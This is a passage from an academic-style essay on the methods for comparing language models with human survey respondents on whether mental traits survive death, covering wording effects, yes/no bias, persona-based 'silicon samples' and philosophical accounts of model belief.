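Berent and Sansiveri's argument depends on trait effects changing between the brain-scan probe and the afterlife probe. One way to measure this change is to subtract the trait effect for the scan from the trait effect for the afterlife. In the table, a positive effect means that epistemic traits scored higher than the others.

| Respondents and wording | Afterlife effect | Scan effect | Afterlife minus scan |
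|---|---|---|---|
| People, assuming an afterlife | +0.13 | −0.25 | 0.38 |
| People, not assuming one | +0.032 | −0.25 | 0.28 |
| GPT-3.5, trait and label | 0.00 | −0.82 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5, trait repeated in full | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5, trait, then "this" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5, "a thought", no trait named | 0.00 | −0.99 | 0.99 |

GPT-3.5 looks twice as dualist as people, half as dualist, or not dualist at all, depending on the wording. Its afterlife answers never change, so all the variation comes from the scan questions. People read only the wording with "this", and on that wording GPT-3.5 scores zero for dualism.

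Even with a single fixed wording, this number could not measure dualism by itself, because different answers can produce it. A respondent who denies that any trait survives death but thinks scanners are bad at detecting thoughts could score 0.38. So could someone who thinks scans detect all traits equally well and that thoughts are much more likely than anger to survive death. A third respondent could say that thoughts are less likely than anger to survive, with an afterlife effect of −0.10, and still score 0.38 if her scan effect were −0.48.

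Guan's results contain a real example of the problem. In some versions, the better forecaster said that a river spirit guided him, and in others that he read a measuring post. GPT-5 gave him an advantage of 11.5 points on natural claims and 4.3 on spiritual ones when he used the post. When he credited the spirit, these became −4.7 and 3.4. The combined figure is

(3.4 − (−4.7)) − (4.3 − 11.5) = 15.3

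His advantage on spiritual claims fell slightly, and the result is positive only because his advantage on natural claims fell much further. The result could therefore be mistaken for evidence that the spirit had made him more credible about spiritual matters. For the same reason, a study of persistence judgements needs to report the averages for both kinds of trait in both probes before combining them.

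### Rules for a fair comparison

Most of these problems have a practical remedy.

| Rule | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Use the same wording and answer options for people and models | Mistaking an effect of wording for a difference between people and models |
| Ask both groups with and without the assumption of an afterlife | Comparing people who accept the premise with models that never received it |
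| Name the trait both with and without its category | Mistaking a reaction to the word "thought" for a judgement about the trait |
| Ask each question in reverse as well | Mistaking a habit of answering "yes" or "no" for a judgement about death |
| Include questions with known answers | Interpreting answers from a model that cannot follow the question |
| Use many paraphrases | Drawing a general conclusion from one unusual sentence |
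| Include wording in the statistics as a source of variance | Treating a result as precise because one wording gave it repeatedly |

Berent and Sansiveri followed several of these rules, though their main tests had no reversed questions. When they varied the afterlife assumption for GPT-3.5 and for people, they asked GPT-3.5 about "this thought" but asked people a shorter question about "this".

*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* shows how hard it is to keep the wording identical. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet received the same dilemmas, options and rating scales as people. But when a model declined to answer because it had no personal feelings or moral preferences, the researchers asked it again to choose one of the options, so its final answer followed an instruction that people had not received. Dropping the refusals instead would leave only the questions that the model was willing to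 answer. Researchers can at least report how often each model refused and whether refusals were more common for some traits.

Questions with known answers should use the same wording as the main questions. A model may answer correctly about one plus one but still produce "no" whenever it reads "after he dies". One way to test for this would be to ask whether John's children will still be able to remember him after he dies, since the correct answer is "yes". If a model answers "no", then its "no" to a question about John's knowledge of right and wrong is little evidence of how it judges mental states after death.

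Bhatt and Ivanova use questions with known answers to correct a model's general bias towards "yes" or "no". They average the log-probability of each word over a set of questions, half with the correct answer "yes" and half "no", and subtract these averages from the model's log-probabilities on new questions. On one set of reading-comprehension questions, this raised the accuracy of the base model Llama-3.1-8B from 59 to 88 per cent. But a correction made for one prompt format kept at least 80 per cent of its benefit in only about one in ten transfers to another format. The rate was also about one in ten for transfers between models, and about one in five between sets of questions. A correction derived from arithmetic questions is therefore unlikely to work for questions about death.

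The correction changes the log-odds of every question by the same amount, so it can turn a "no" into a "yes" but can't change the order of the traits. If GPT-3.5 ranked hunger above love before the correction, it would still do so afterward.

### Leaning towards "yes" or "no"

People have a mild tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate of about 10 per cent for this effect. Many models tend to answer "No" instead. In Bhatt and Ivanova's tests, all 12 models showed a moderate bias towards "No" on questions where half the correct answers were "yes". People might therefore say more often than models that a trait survives death, even if both judged death the same way.

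Braun tested five models on English legal questions, first as a choice between two options and then in several yes-or-no forms. He concluded that models favour the word "no" whether they are asked if they agree or disagree, but his counts better fit a tendency to reject the statement in a yes-or-no question, whether that takes a "yes" or a "no". GPT-4o rejected the first option 1,265 times out of 3,394 when it chose between the two. It answered "no" 1,977 times when asked whether it agreed with the first option and "yes" 1,918 times when asked whether it *disagreed*, and both answers reject that option.

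The other four models also rejected the first option more often in both forms of the question than when they chose between the two options. Braun's conclusion comes from comparing "no" answers to the reversed question with choices of the second option, but a "no" to that question favours the first option. Llama-3.1-8B answered "yes" to most questions in both forms, so it may often have failed to process the reversal. There was no consistent pattern in German and Polish.

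A reversed question about John might ask whether he will have *lost* the ability to tell right from wrong after he dies. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.1 when asked if he will still have the ability, and 0.5 when asked if he will have lost it. The probability that the ability persists is then 0.1 by the first answer and 0.5 by the second, where "no" means that it persists. The average is 0.3, and the difference of 0.4 is the lean towards "no". Nobody put reversed questions to GPT-3.5. If it had also answered "no" when asked whether John would lose his abilities, its zeros would not be evidence of any view about death.

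Huang separated several possible causes of a model's lean towards "yes" or "no" in an experiment with ten recent models and 20 moral dilemmas. Huang asked whether the model approved or opposed an action, varied whether "yes" or "no" came first, and sometimes replaced the words with neutral labels such as A and B. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible lean, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning leaned towards "no" by 0.91, of which 0.70 came from the word itself and 0.21 from its position.

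GPT-5.6 Luna showed almost no bias when the answers were labelled "yes" and "no", but with neutral labels it favoured whichever label meant "yes" by 0.42. A reversed yes-or-no question would therefore have made this model look unbiased. Cheung, who led an earlier study of such answers to moral dilemmas, told 404 Media that the bias was surprising because people do not show it.

A model with a firm view can also appear unbiased. Huang describes the effect of a question's form with the formula

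p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m) / s))

where θ is the model's view of the matter, m is the push from the form of the question, and s is how gradually its answers change as its view changes. Let m be 0.2 and s be 0.1. If the model is undecided (θ = 0), the two forms of the question give 0.88 and 0.12. If it is strongly opposed (θ = −0.9), they give 0.0009 and 0.00002, and the push seems to have vanished. A model that firmly denies life after death could therefore pass a test with reversed questions and still be easily swayed on questions where it was less certain.

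Huang found that models answer much more consistently when they give ratings instead of "yes" or "no". When they rated each action and its alternative separately, their scores varied little across scales and wordings. These ratings also correlated well with the decisions that the models wrote in their own words (typically 0.87). For John, this would mean separately rating how likely it is that he can still tell right from wrong and how likely it is that he no longer can.

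### Wording as a source of variance

Some changes of format matter much more than others. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts for models from four families and measured each model's consistency, which is how often it gave its most common answer. If eight of ten versions of a question produce "no", the consistency is 0.8.

| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Questions about opinions and values |
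|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

Models were less consistent on opinion questions, which are more like questions about the afterlife. But the researchers set the temperature to 0, so some of the changed answers may reflect tiny shifts in probability on questions where the model's top answers were almost equally likely.

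Question format can also affect comparisons between models and people. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that renaming two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" shifted models' judgements. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements, which researchers had used to compare models with people, are unreliable. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved a small model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same size as GPT-3.5's trait effect when the scan question named the trait in full. To address this, the researchers reversed the scale for half of the samples. *QSTN* (2025) describes software that automatically reverses or shuffles options and can also remove the "don't know" option.

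When a study averages over many wordings, its statistics should also account for how much the results differ between wordings. GPT-3.5's trait effects in the five brain-scan wordings were 0.82, 0.02, 0.99, 0.20 and 0.00, with epistemic traits lower wherever there was a difference. The average is 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.47. If we treat the five wordings as the sample, the standard error is 0.47 / √5, or 0.21, and t is about 1.9, which is too weak to rule out chance with only five wordings. The published test for the first wording alone, which compares traits, gives a t of 16.87.

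The same calculation for GPT-3 has the opposite outcome. Its five effects were much smaller, averaging 0.056, but so similar that t is about 4.6. The wordings are not a random sample of paraphrases, because they differed on purpose and two of them named no trait. Still, the test across traits can only show that GPT-3.5 distinguished thoughts from other traits in one particular sentence. GPT-3.5's five results give little reason to expect that it would do so in the next sentence a researcher might write. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) proposes a significance test designed to give stable results across equivalent prompts.

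### One session or eighty separate questions

Even with identical wording, people and GPT-3.5 may have faced different questions, because people judged the traits in one session while GPT-3.5 received each one alone. Someone who has just considered whether a dead man can squat may find it more natural to say that he still knows right from wrong, because she can contrast the two traits. Such comparisons could explain part of the trait effect in people, but GPT-3.5 could not make them.

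Earlier questions affect how people answer later ones. Kang cites a 1997 Gallup poll in which 50 per cent of Americans called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, but 57 per cent when asked about Al Gore first. Gore's figure fell from 68 to 60 per cent when the question about him came second. Yet *SCBO* (2026), which proposes ways to group survey questions, notes that researchers usually give a model each question in a separate prompt.

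Asking questions together also changes models' answers. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), models scored a description of a new business on ten criteria, and many scores differed depending on whether the models received the criteria together or one at a time. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), Gemini answered a whole media survey in the role of 1,144 people described to it. Up to 14 per cent of these simulated people changed their answer to a question between two runs with the questions in the same order, and up to 32 per cent did when the order was random.

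Question order affects some models more than others. When the researchers in *CAPE* (2025) rearranged the questions, the personality scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo stayed stable, while those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B changed considerably. Guan had models rate scientific and religious beliefs before and after an expert admitted that the explanation was unknown or a mystery. In one condition, Claude Haiku 4.5's confidence in science fell by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale when the science questions came first, and by 1.95 when they followed the religious ones. But Guan's main finding was that calling something a mystery weakened scientific beliefs more than religious ones, and this effect was almost the same size when the two subjects were in separate conversations.

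Giving the model all 80 traits in one conversation would make its task more like people's, but each answer would become part of the text that the model continues, so a "no" to the first few traits could make "no" more likely for the rest. People may also try to be consistent, but nobody has shown that the two effects are equally strong. Randomizing the order of the traits would at least spread the effect evenly across them.

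The opposite change is to show each person only one trait. To get 20 answers for each of the 80 traits, researchers would need 1,600 people for each probe. That is far more than the groups of twenty in the original study but far fewer than the 10,195 people who answered questions about Bill's grandmother. If people still favoured thoughts, their answers could be compared directly with those of a model that receives each trait alone. If the preference disappeared, the contrast between traits would have produced it, and researchers could not expect a model tested one trait at a time to show it.

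Similar answers would not mean that people and models arrived at them in the same way. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about surveys in general. People get tired and skip questions, while a model's answers depend on its statistical training and on how its developers adjusted it. A participant who reads "after he dies" may also think of someone she has lost.

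## Can a model told to answer as a person stand in for human respondents?

GPT-3.5 answered the questions about John without a persona. A researcher could instead use hundreds of persona prompts with different profiles to produce a simulated survey, or *silicon sample*. If the method worked for persistence judgements, psychologists could find out in an afternoon what people in 24 countries think a dead grandmother can still do.

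No one appears to have tried this with questions about whether mental states survive death. The evidence comes from surveys about politics, values and personality, and from Guan's experiments on trust, which included questions about religion.

### How well a profile predicts answers

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) traces the term "silicon samples" to Lisa Argyle and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that a language model could reproduce how survey answers were distributed in different demographic groups. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) reran 154 published experiments with GPT-4 as the participant. GPT-4 reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions.

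That difference matters here because the finding that people say mental traits survive more often than bodily ones is a main effect. Berent's argument for dualism rests on an interaction, in which people rate thoughts lower than other traits in one task but not in the other.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) make the best current case for simulation in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, a study they have since updated with Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer spoke for about two hours with each of 1,052 American adults, who also filled in surveys. The model then predicted each person's answers to General Social Survey questions, which the researchers had withheld from it.

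| Method | Answers predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0 |
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3 |
| Demographic profile | 60.4 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5 |

A demographic profile predicted answers barely better than assuming that everyone gave the most common one. The full record closed most of the remaining gap, but it required two hours with each person, so researchers still had to find respondents. Interviews helped more than surveys on questions about religion, class and well-being. This is encouraging for persistence judgements, since an interview might reveal a family altar that a question about "life after death" would miss.

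Accuracy also varies by subject. Ku (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, gave three models some of each Taiwanese respondent's answers and had them predict that person's answers to other questions. They were right 52 per cent of the time, within six points of a statistical model trained on answers from the same population. Accuracy ranged from 67 per cent on party politics to 23 per cent on Taiwan's sovereignty, so success with one subject is weak evidence of how well a model would predict answers about death.

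### Right about the question, wrong about the person

Ahn and colleagues explain how a simulation can look accurate while knowing almost nothing about the people in it. They split each answer into parts:

answer = item average + person's general tendency + person's tendency on this item + noise

In the grandmother study, 59 per cent of respondents said that she still loves Bill, which is the item average for love. Some people have a general tendency to say "yes" to most traits. A person can also have a tendency on particular items, such as thinking that the grandmother can hear Bill but no longer knows what he likes to eat.

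To separate these parts from noise, the researchers used a survey in which about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice. After they removed the item averages, 61 per cent of the remaining variance was stable, and 55 of those 61 points were specific to particular items. The model recovered about a tenth of this item-specific part, whereas people's own earlier answers recovered 58 per cent. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the model's predictions.

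This mistake would be easy to make with persistence judgements. By our calculation from the 24-country percentages, a simulation that ignored the profiles and always answered "no" to all six questions would match about 68 per cent of the real answers. Changing its answer about love to "yes" would raise this to 71 per cent.

A simulation could match the percentage of people who say each trait survives and still misrepresent how individuals combine their answers. About 39 per cent of participants said that none of the six traits survives. If each person's six answers were unrelated, the same percentages would produce only about 8 per cent who gave that response. A simulated sample with unrelated answers would therefore lack most of these people, and comparing averages would not reveal the error.

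Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, devised a measure for this problem. They treat each person's answers to 100 questions as a point and find the nearest simulated respondent:

coverage gap = d(person to nearest simulated respondent) / d(person to nearest other person)

Here d is the 95th percentile of the distances, so the measure emphasizes the people the simulation represents worst. A second sample of real people scores about 1. Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on the World Values Survey in the United States, and between 1.28 and 1.37 on an American election survey. Drawing each answer separately from the real percentages, as in the calculation about the grandmother, gave 1.16 on the first survey and 1.25 on the second.

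That baseline had an advantage because it started from the real percentages and the models did not. When the researchers corrected the models' percentages to match the real ones, the gap shrank but did not close. Most of the six models were small. The larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better on the election survey, but still worse than a statistical model that also reproduced the relations between pairs of questions.

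### Too little variety

Models tend to repeat the same answer when asked a question many times. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, had GPT-4o answer opinion questions 50 times in the role of the same person. It gave the same answer every time for 57 per cent of the person-question pairs. When they asked it for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78 per cent of cases.

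Repeating an answer isn't always a fault, because a real person asked 50 times whether the grandmother still loves Bill would probably keep giving the same answer too. But a short profile fits many people who would answer differently. In Morocco, 55 per cent of participants said that the grandmother still loves Bill. If a model were told only that its character was Moroccan and always chose the more likely answer, every simulated Moroccan would say "yes".

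Post-training makes the problem worse. Jang and colleagues asked successive versions of one model, OLMo-2, to choose answers at random in given proportions. They measured the error by *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of proportions and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.44 after the last stage of post-training. In another model family, further training on text without instructions did not have this effect.

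Asking a model directly for the proportions works better than having it answer as many individuals. When GPT-4o estimated in a single reply how Americans would divide on a question, its average error was 0.22, compared with 0.46 when the researchers combined the answers of 100 simulated people. Someone who wants to know what share of Moroccans say that love survives death might do better to ask for an estimate than to simulate 300 Moroccans. But an estimate can't show whether the people who say that love survives also say that hearing does.

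Models newer than GPT-4o still have this problem. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that recent frontier models estimate population averages moderately well but understate how much opinions vary. Claude Opus 5.5's answers had 70 per cent of the human spread when it was given demographic profiles, and 87 per cent when it was given interviews and surveys. Ku found the same narrowing in ordinary statistical models, so it comes partly from choosing the most likely answer for each person.

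More varied answers do not by themselves make a simulation more faithful. Ahn and colleagues examined a version of GPT-4.1 that other researchers had trained further on people's survey answers. After that training, the spread of the model's answers rose from 63 to 93 per cent of the spread among people, but the model became worse at predicting which person would give which answer.

### Matching beliefs but not reactions

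Guan's three studies test whether a model in the role of a believer also changes its answers as a believer would. They measure trust in *testimony* (what other people say), not beliefs about which traits survive death. The six models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama-3.3-70B.

In the study of experts who admit ignorance, Guan built profiles from 1,004 participants in an earlier experiment by Davoodi and Lombrozo. Each participant held a religious or scientific belief without knowing how or why it was true. The model answered as each participant and rated its confidence from 1 to 7. It then read that a trusted expert who shared the belief had said either "It's unknown" or "It's a mystery" about the explanation, and rated its confidence again.

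| | People | Six models with profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Religious belief, initial confidence | 5.39 | 5.08 to 5.49 |
| Scientific belief, initial confidence | 5.93 | 5.27 to 6.02 |
| Religious belief, change after "unknown" | −0.61 | −0.63 to −0.12 |
| Religious belief, change after "mystery" | −0.61 | −0.25 to +0.09 |
| Scientific belief, change after "unknown" | −1.00 | −1.24 to −0.61 |
| Scientific belief, change after "mystery" | −1.13 | −1.58 to −1.01 |

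When the expert called a religious matter a mystery, people lost 0.61 points of confidence and the models lost almost none. A researcher who checked only initial confidence would have missed this difference and called the simulation a success. Asking the models again without an expert changed their ratings very little.

The match in initial confidence is also less impressive than it looks. Without profiles, the same models rated the religious beliefs between 2.10 and 3.38, but the two prompts also differed in wording. The prompt with a profile introduced the statement as a belief "that you hold", while the prompt without one presented it as a claim to consider. Telling a model that it holds a belief could by itself raise its rating above the middle of the scale, whatever the profile contains.

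The difference between the models' reactions and people's is more certain for some models than for others. Guan calculates how much more "mystery" reduces confidence than "unknown" does, and compares this extra loss for scientific and religious beliefs. Among people, the extra loss was 0.10 points greater for science than for religion, with a standard error of 0.14. Among the models, it was between 0.40 and 0.94 points greater. DeepSeek had the lowest figure, which is only about two standard errors from the figure for people.

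A second part of the study used fixed beliefs, including that the soul leaves the body after death and that some form of life continues. Three models rated how much the expert's answer threatened these beliefs. Compared with "unknown", people found "mystery" slightly more threatening to science than to religion. The difference was 0.30 points for people and between 1.17 and 3.17 points for the models, on a scale from −3 to +3. The models seem to have learned a real convention that mystery is more acceptable in religion than in science, and to apply it more strictly than people do.

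Guan's study of scientists and spiritual leaders found a similar strictness. Its 301 profiles came from the same 24-country survey as the grandmother story. Participants had rated the credibility of obscure New-Age statements, such as one describing the cosmos as "an interface between faith and empathy". Their ratings averaged 4.34 out of 7 when a statement came from a particle physicist and 3.69 when it came from a spiritual leader.

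Without profiles, all six models reversed people's preference for the scientist and rated the spiritual leader more credible, by 0.53 to 4.60 points. With profiles, four still did, by 0.32 to 0.84 points, and the other two rated the speakers almost equally. When Guan replaced the New-Age words with equally meaningless physics vocabulary, all six models with profiles preferred the scientist. The models' ratings apparently depended on whether the speaker suited the vocabulary, whereas people trusted the scientist even on spiritual matters. However, Guan used only two statements of each kind, and the models rated the two speakers in separate requests, while each participant rated both in one session.

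The speaker also matters in the grandmother story. People were about ten points more likely to say that a trait survives if Bill heard the news from a priest instead of a doctor. A model that matches speakers to subjects so strictly might react much more strongly to the priest than people did, even if its average across the two versions matched theirs.

The village study has no human participants, so it can't show that models differ from people, but it does show that models can answer in line with a premise about spirits. They rated spiritual explanations much higher after Guan told them that spirits exist in the village and that the dead stay nearby for a time. GPT-3.5, by contrast, still denied every trait when told to assume an afterlife.

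Four of the six models still trusted the better river forecaster over the other by a smaller margin on spiritual causes than on natural ones. Qwen no longer made this distinction, and Llama had never trusted the better forecaster much more than the other about anything except the river's future level.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers also depended on how the forecaster explained his success. When answering as a villager, it gave him an advantage of 3.0 points on spiritual claims if he said he read a measuring post, and 14.4 points if he credited a river spirit. Guan cautions that the models may have been playing a believer instead of reasoning from the premise. The same doubt would apply if a model answering as a person said that a dead woman still loves her grandson.

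### Which people should a persona represent?

A researcher could ask the model to answer as a typical human, a typical Moroccan, a person of a given age and education, or someone with particular values. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) compares these four kinds of prompt. "A typical human" makes little sense for persistence judgements, because 31 per cent of the Dutch sample and 82 per cent of the Singaporean sample said that the grandmother still loves Bill.

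Telling a model only a person's country isn't enough either. The 362 Turkish participants in the grandmother study came from an online panel, and three-quarters of them were men. They reported religiosity of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.70 for the Moroccans. Only 28 per cent of the Turkish participants said that love survives. A model that correctly described Turkey as a whole could still be wrong about them.

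Within the sample, more religious people favoured mental over bodily traits more strongly. But Hoogeveen and colleagues found that people tended to favour mental traits less in countries where religion is more normal (a correlation of −0.48). A model that treated everyone from a religious country as devout would therefore tend to misjudge how strongly they favour mental traits, even if it had learned correctly what devout people say.

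More detailed profiles don't guarantee better answers. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested two models with profiles listing up to eight attributes of each American respondent, including religious denomination. The profiles didn't clearly improve the answers overall, and they distorted the answers of underrepresented groups more than others. Both models were small, and one, Llama-2-13B, was already old.

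Simulating people from the past is also difficult. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can write as people did between 1831 and 1930. In one task, models had to say what happens to the soul after death, as *The Theosophical Forum* might have put it in 1903. No model represented the period fully persuasively. The researchers note that models asked for a "Victorian" view produce stilted references to propriety, though people in 1876 disagreed as much as people do now. Similarly, a model asked for "a Catholic view" of the grandmother could produce doctrine, though many Catholics might say that she knows nothing.

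### A test on individual profiles

The grandmother study contains most of what a proper test would need. Its 10,195 participants each judged six traits, and the survey also recorded their country, religious practice and beliefs. Guan has turned 301 of these records into profiles. A researcher could give a model each profile, along with the story version that person read and the six questions, in a single session and in the person's own language.

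The profile would need to change because Guan's version includes the person's belief in an afterlife, which nearly gives away the answers. Running the test with and without that item would show whether the model can predict persistence judgements from the rest of a person's religious life or can only restate an explicit belief.

The researcher should score each trait separately and compare the model with someone who knows only the average answer in each country. The researcher should also swap profiles between people from the same country. If the predictions remain equally accurate, the model is not using anything about the individual. In one dataset that Ahn and colleagues studied, swapping profiles removed nearly all of the model's small success at predicting how people differed from the average.

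A good simulation should also reproduce the combinations of answers people give, including the large group who say "no" to everything, as well as the ten-point difference between the doctor's and the priest's versions. People do not always repeat their answers, so asking some participants again after two weeks would show how accurate a simulation could be.

The existing data can't provide the final test, because Hoogeveen and colleagues have put them online and printed the percentages for every country. A model could have learned from their article that 31 per cent of the Dutch sample said "yes" to love. Underwood and colleagues checked for memorised material by removing obscure names from passages and asking four models to fill them in, and the models failed all 240 times. Researchers could similarly remove figures from the table of countries and ask a model to supply them, although failure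 would not prove that the model had never seen them.

It would be safer to recruit new participants and keep their answers private until the models have finished answering. The new survey could add anger, jealousy and kindness, which would also test whether people idealise the dead. Simulations might help choose the wording beforehand. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) recommends this use as long as a human pilot and a full human study follow.

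## Does a model's answer show that it believes anything about death?

Suppose a model answers "no" when a researcher asks whether a dead woman still loves her grandson, but "yes" when told to answer as a devout churchgoer. No one has run exactly this test, but Guan found a similar pattern in six models, which expressed far more confidence in religious beliefs when answering as believers than when answering as themselves. Does a model that gives both answers believe that the woman's love has ended, believe that it continues, or have no belief about it?

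### Four claims and the evidence they need

People might use a model's "no" to support any of four claims, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The training text contains a pattern of denying survival | The text itself, or answers from base models trained on different texts |
| The model reliably answers "no" | The same answer across paraphrases, reversed questions and repeated runs |
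| Something inside the model represents that the trait ends, and this drives the answer | Measurements of the model's internal activity, and experiments that alter it |
| The model believes that the trait ends | Whatever the correct theory of belief requires |

A chat model's answer is weak evidence even about its training text, because post-training may have changed the answer. Berent and Sansiveri gave the afterlife probe only to GPT-3.5, which had been post-trained, so its answers about John can't show what people have written about death.

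A model's reliability is easier to test than its beliefs. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, warn that a single output on a single item is a poor estimate of what a model can do. GPT-3.5 answered that mental states do not persist after death in every wording of the afterlife probe, but nobody asked it the reversed questions.

Nobody has looked for an internal state behind a model's persistence judgements. Whether a model believes anything depends on what belief is, and philosophers disagree about that. Under some theories, a model could believe something even if no single state inside it represented what it believed.

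### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act, feel and think in certain ways. His example is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone who believes this will say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them and think less of the taste of a friend who buys a pair. He compares beliefs to personality traits. Anyone who reliably acts, feels and thinks like an extravert is an extravert, however her brain produces that pattern.

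Because feelings are part of the pattern, Schwitzgebel thinks a system without consciousness could at best be a borderline believer. For practical purposes, he therefore defines *belief\**, which requires only the right behaviour. A language model has a belief\* if it consistently states the belief when asked, often states it when it bears on another question, rarely denies it or claims not to know, draws the obvious conclusions from it, and doesn't change its answer without new evidence.

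A model that says "no" about the grandmother in every wording meets the condition about direct questions. To meet the others, it would have to answer consistently when a widow asks whether her late husband knows about the new baby. A model that answers "no" when given only two options, but writes "nobody knows" in a longer reply, claims ignorance too often to have the belief\*.

The believer's profile raises a further problem, because a description of a churchgoer is no evidence about what happens after death, and a model with a stable belief\* shouldn't change its answer because of one. But dispositions show only when nothing interferes with them. Schwitzgebel mentions an actor preparing to play a character who likes plaid dungarees. The actor may praise them all week and still find them hideous. If the profile similarly leads the model to play a role, its direct "no" could still express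 a belief\*.

But it is hard to say which circumstances are normal for a model. The actor goes home after the performance and dresses as he likes, but a chat model that answers a direct question is still doing what a company trained it to do. A model that a church used as a virtual pastor might answer as a believer in almost every conversation.

Schwitzgebel judged that the models of early 2025 did not generally have beliefs\*. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes the reverse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted itself within a single answer about which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. Both did better on common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Newer models give much the same answers when researchers repeat a survey, so changing the profile is now a harder test than repeating the survey.

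He recommends attributing a belief\* whenever doing so is good enough for the purpose at hand. Saying that a model believes\* death is the end may be good enough to predict its answers to a yes-or-no survey, but it isn't enough to predict what the model would tell a grieving child.

Some philosophers object that a scientific account of belief has to describe the structures that produce behaviour. Schwitzgebel replies that such an account would cover only humans or similar animals, and we also want to ask whether an alien believes something. But models raise a problem that aliens don't. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which is about consciousness, points out that animals do not learn to show pain by imitating other animals in pain, whereas models learn to talk about experience by imitating people. Similarly, a model that imitates people who reject the afterlife will sound like them,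 whether or not it has anything like their belief.

### Quasi-beliefs

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed the term *quasi-belief* to leave open whether models have real beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that what has the quasi-belief is the virtual entity users talk to. This entity is tied to one conversation and its memory, and is neither the model as a whole nor the hardware it runs on.

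On this account, the two answers about the grandmother do not conflict, because each conversation contains a different entity, and the two have different quasi-beliefs about whether her love has ended or continues.

GPT-3.5 answered each question about John in a separate conversation and with a single word, which leaves very little to interpret. *Interpretationists*, who hold that to have beliefs is to be interpretable as having them, often add a further condition. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that Daniel Dennett and others require that attributing beliefs to a system explain its behaviour better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact. GPT-3.5's answers don't meet this condition, because a tendency to produce "no" after the words "after he dies" explains them at least as well as a belief about death.

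*AI Wellbeing* still concludes that *language agents* have beliefs according to all viable interpretationist theories and all viable theories that define belief by observable behaviour. Language agents are models running inside software that lets them store memories, make plans and act on those plans. They do much more than GPT-3.5 did in this study, so there is more behaviour for beliefs to explain.

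Lopez-Sola and colleagues use "belief" in this modest sense, to mean whatever helps to predict a model's behaviour. In one of their experiments, the instruction "You are a philosopher" moved models' answers towards a spiritual view of reality but didn't change their ratings of how good, safe, enticing or alive the world is. Quasi-beliefs about spiritual matters may therefore be among the easier ones to change with a short instruction.

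In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) objects that by this standard we could credit even ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, with a quasi-desire to know more about its users. ELIZA seems to differ from a modern model in kind, not just in degree. Congdon thinks philosophers will eventually have to decide whether models have real beliefs. Someone who only wants to predict what a model will say about the dead doesn't need to settle that question.

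### Role play and next-word prediction

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has argued that we should think of chatbots as playing roles. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) remarks that suitable prompts can make them adopt an endless variety of personas. On this account, the model writes whatever suits its character. It would say that the grandmother still loves Bill when playing a churchgoer, and that she doesn't when playing the cautious assistant the company trained it to play, without itself believing either answer.

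This explains why a profile can change the answer even though it contains no evidence about death. It also means that, because the assistant is a character too, the direct answer is no more sincere than the one given with a profile.

But something that plays a role can still have beliefs of its own. An actor who plays a priest has his own opinion about heaven, which we can't learn from his lines. The character may also have beliefs. If a model played the same assistant in every conversation, and the assistant's view of death consistently shaped its advice, the assistant would meet Schwitzgebel's conditions for a belief\*. Some philosophers think that if anything here has a mind, it is the character and not the underlying model.

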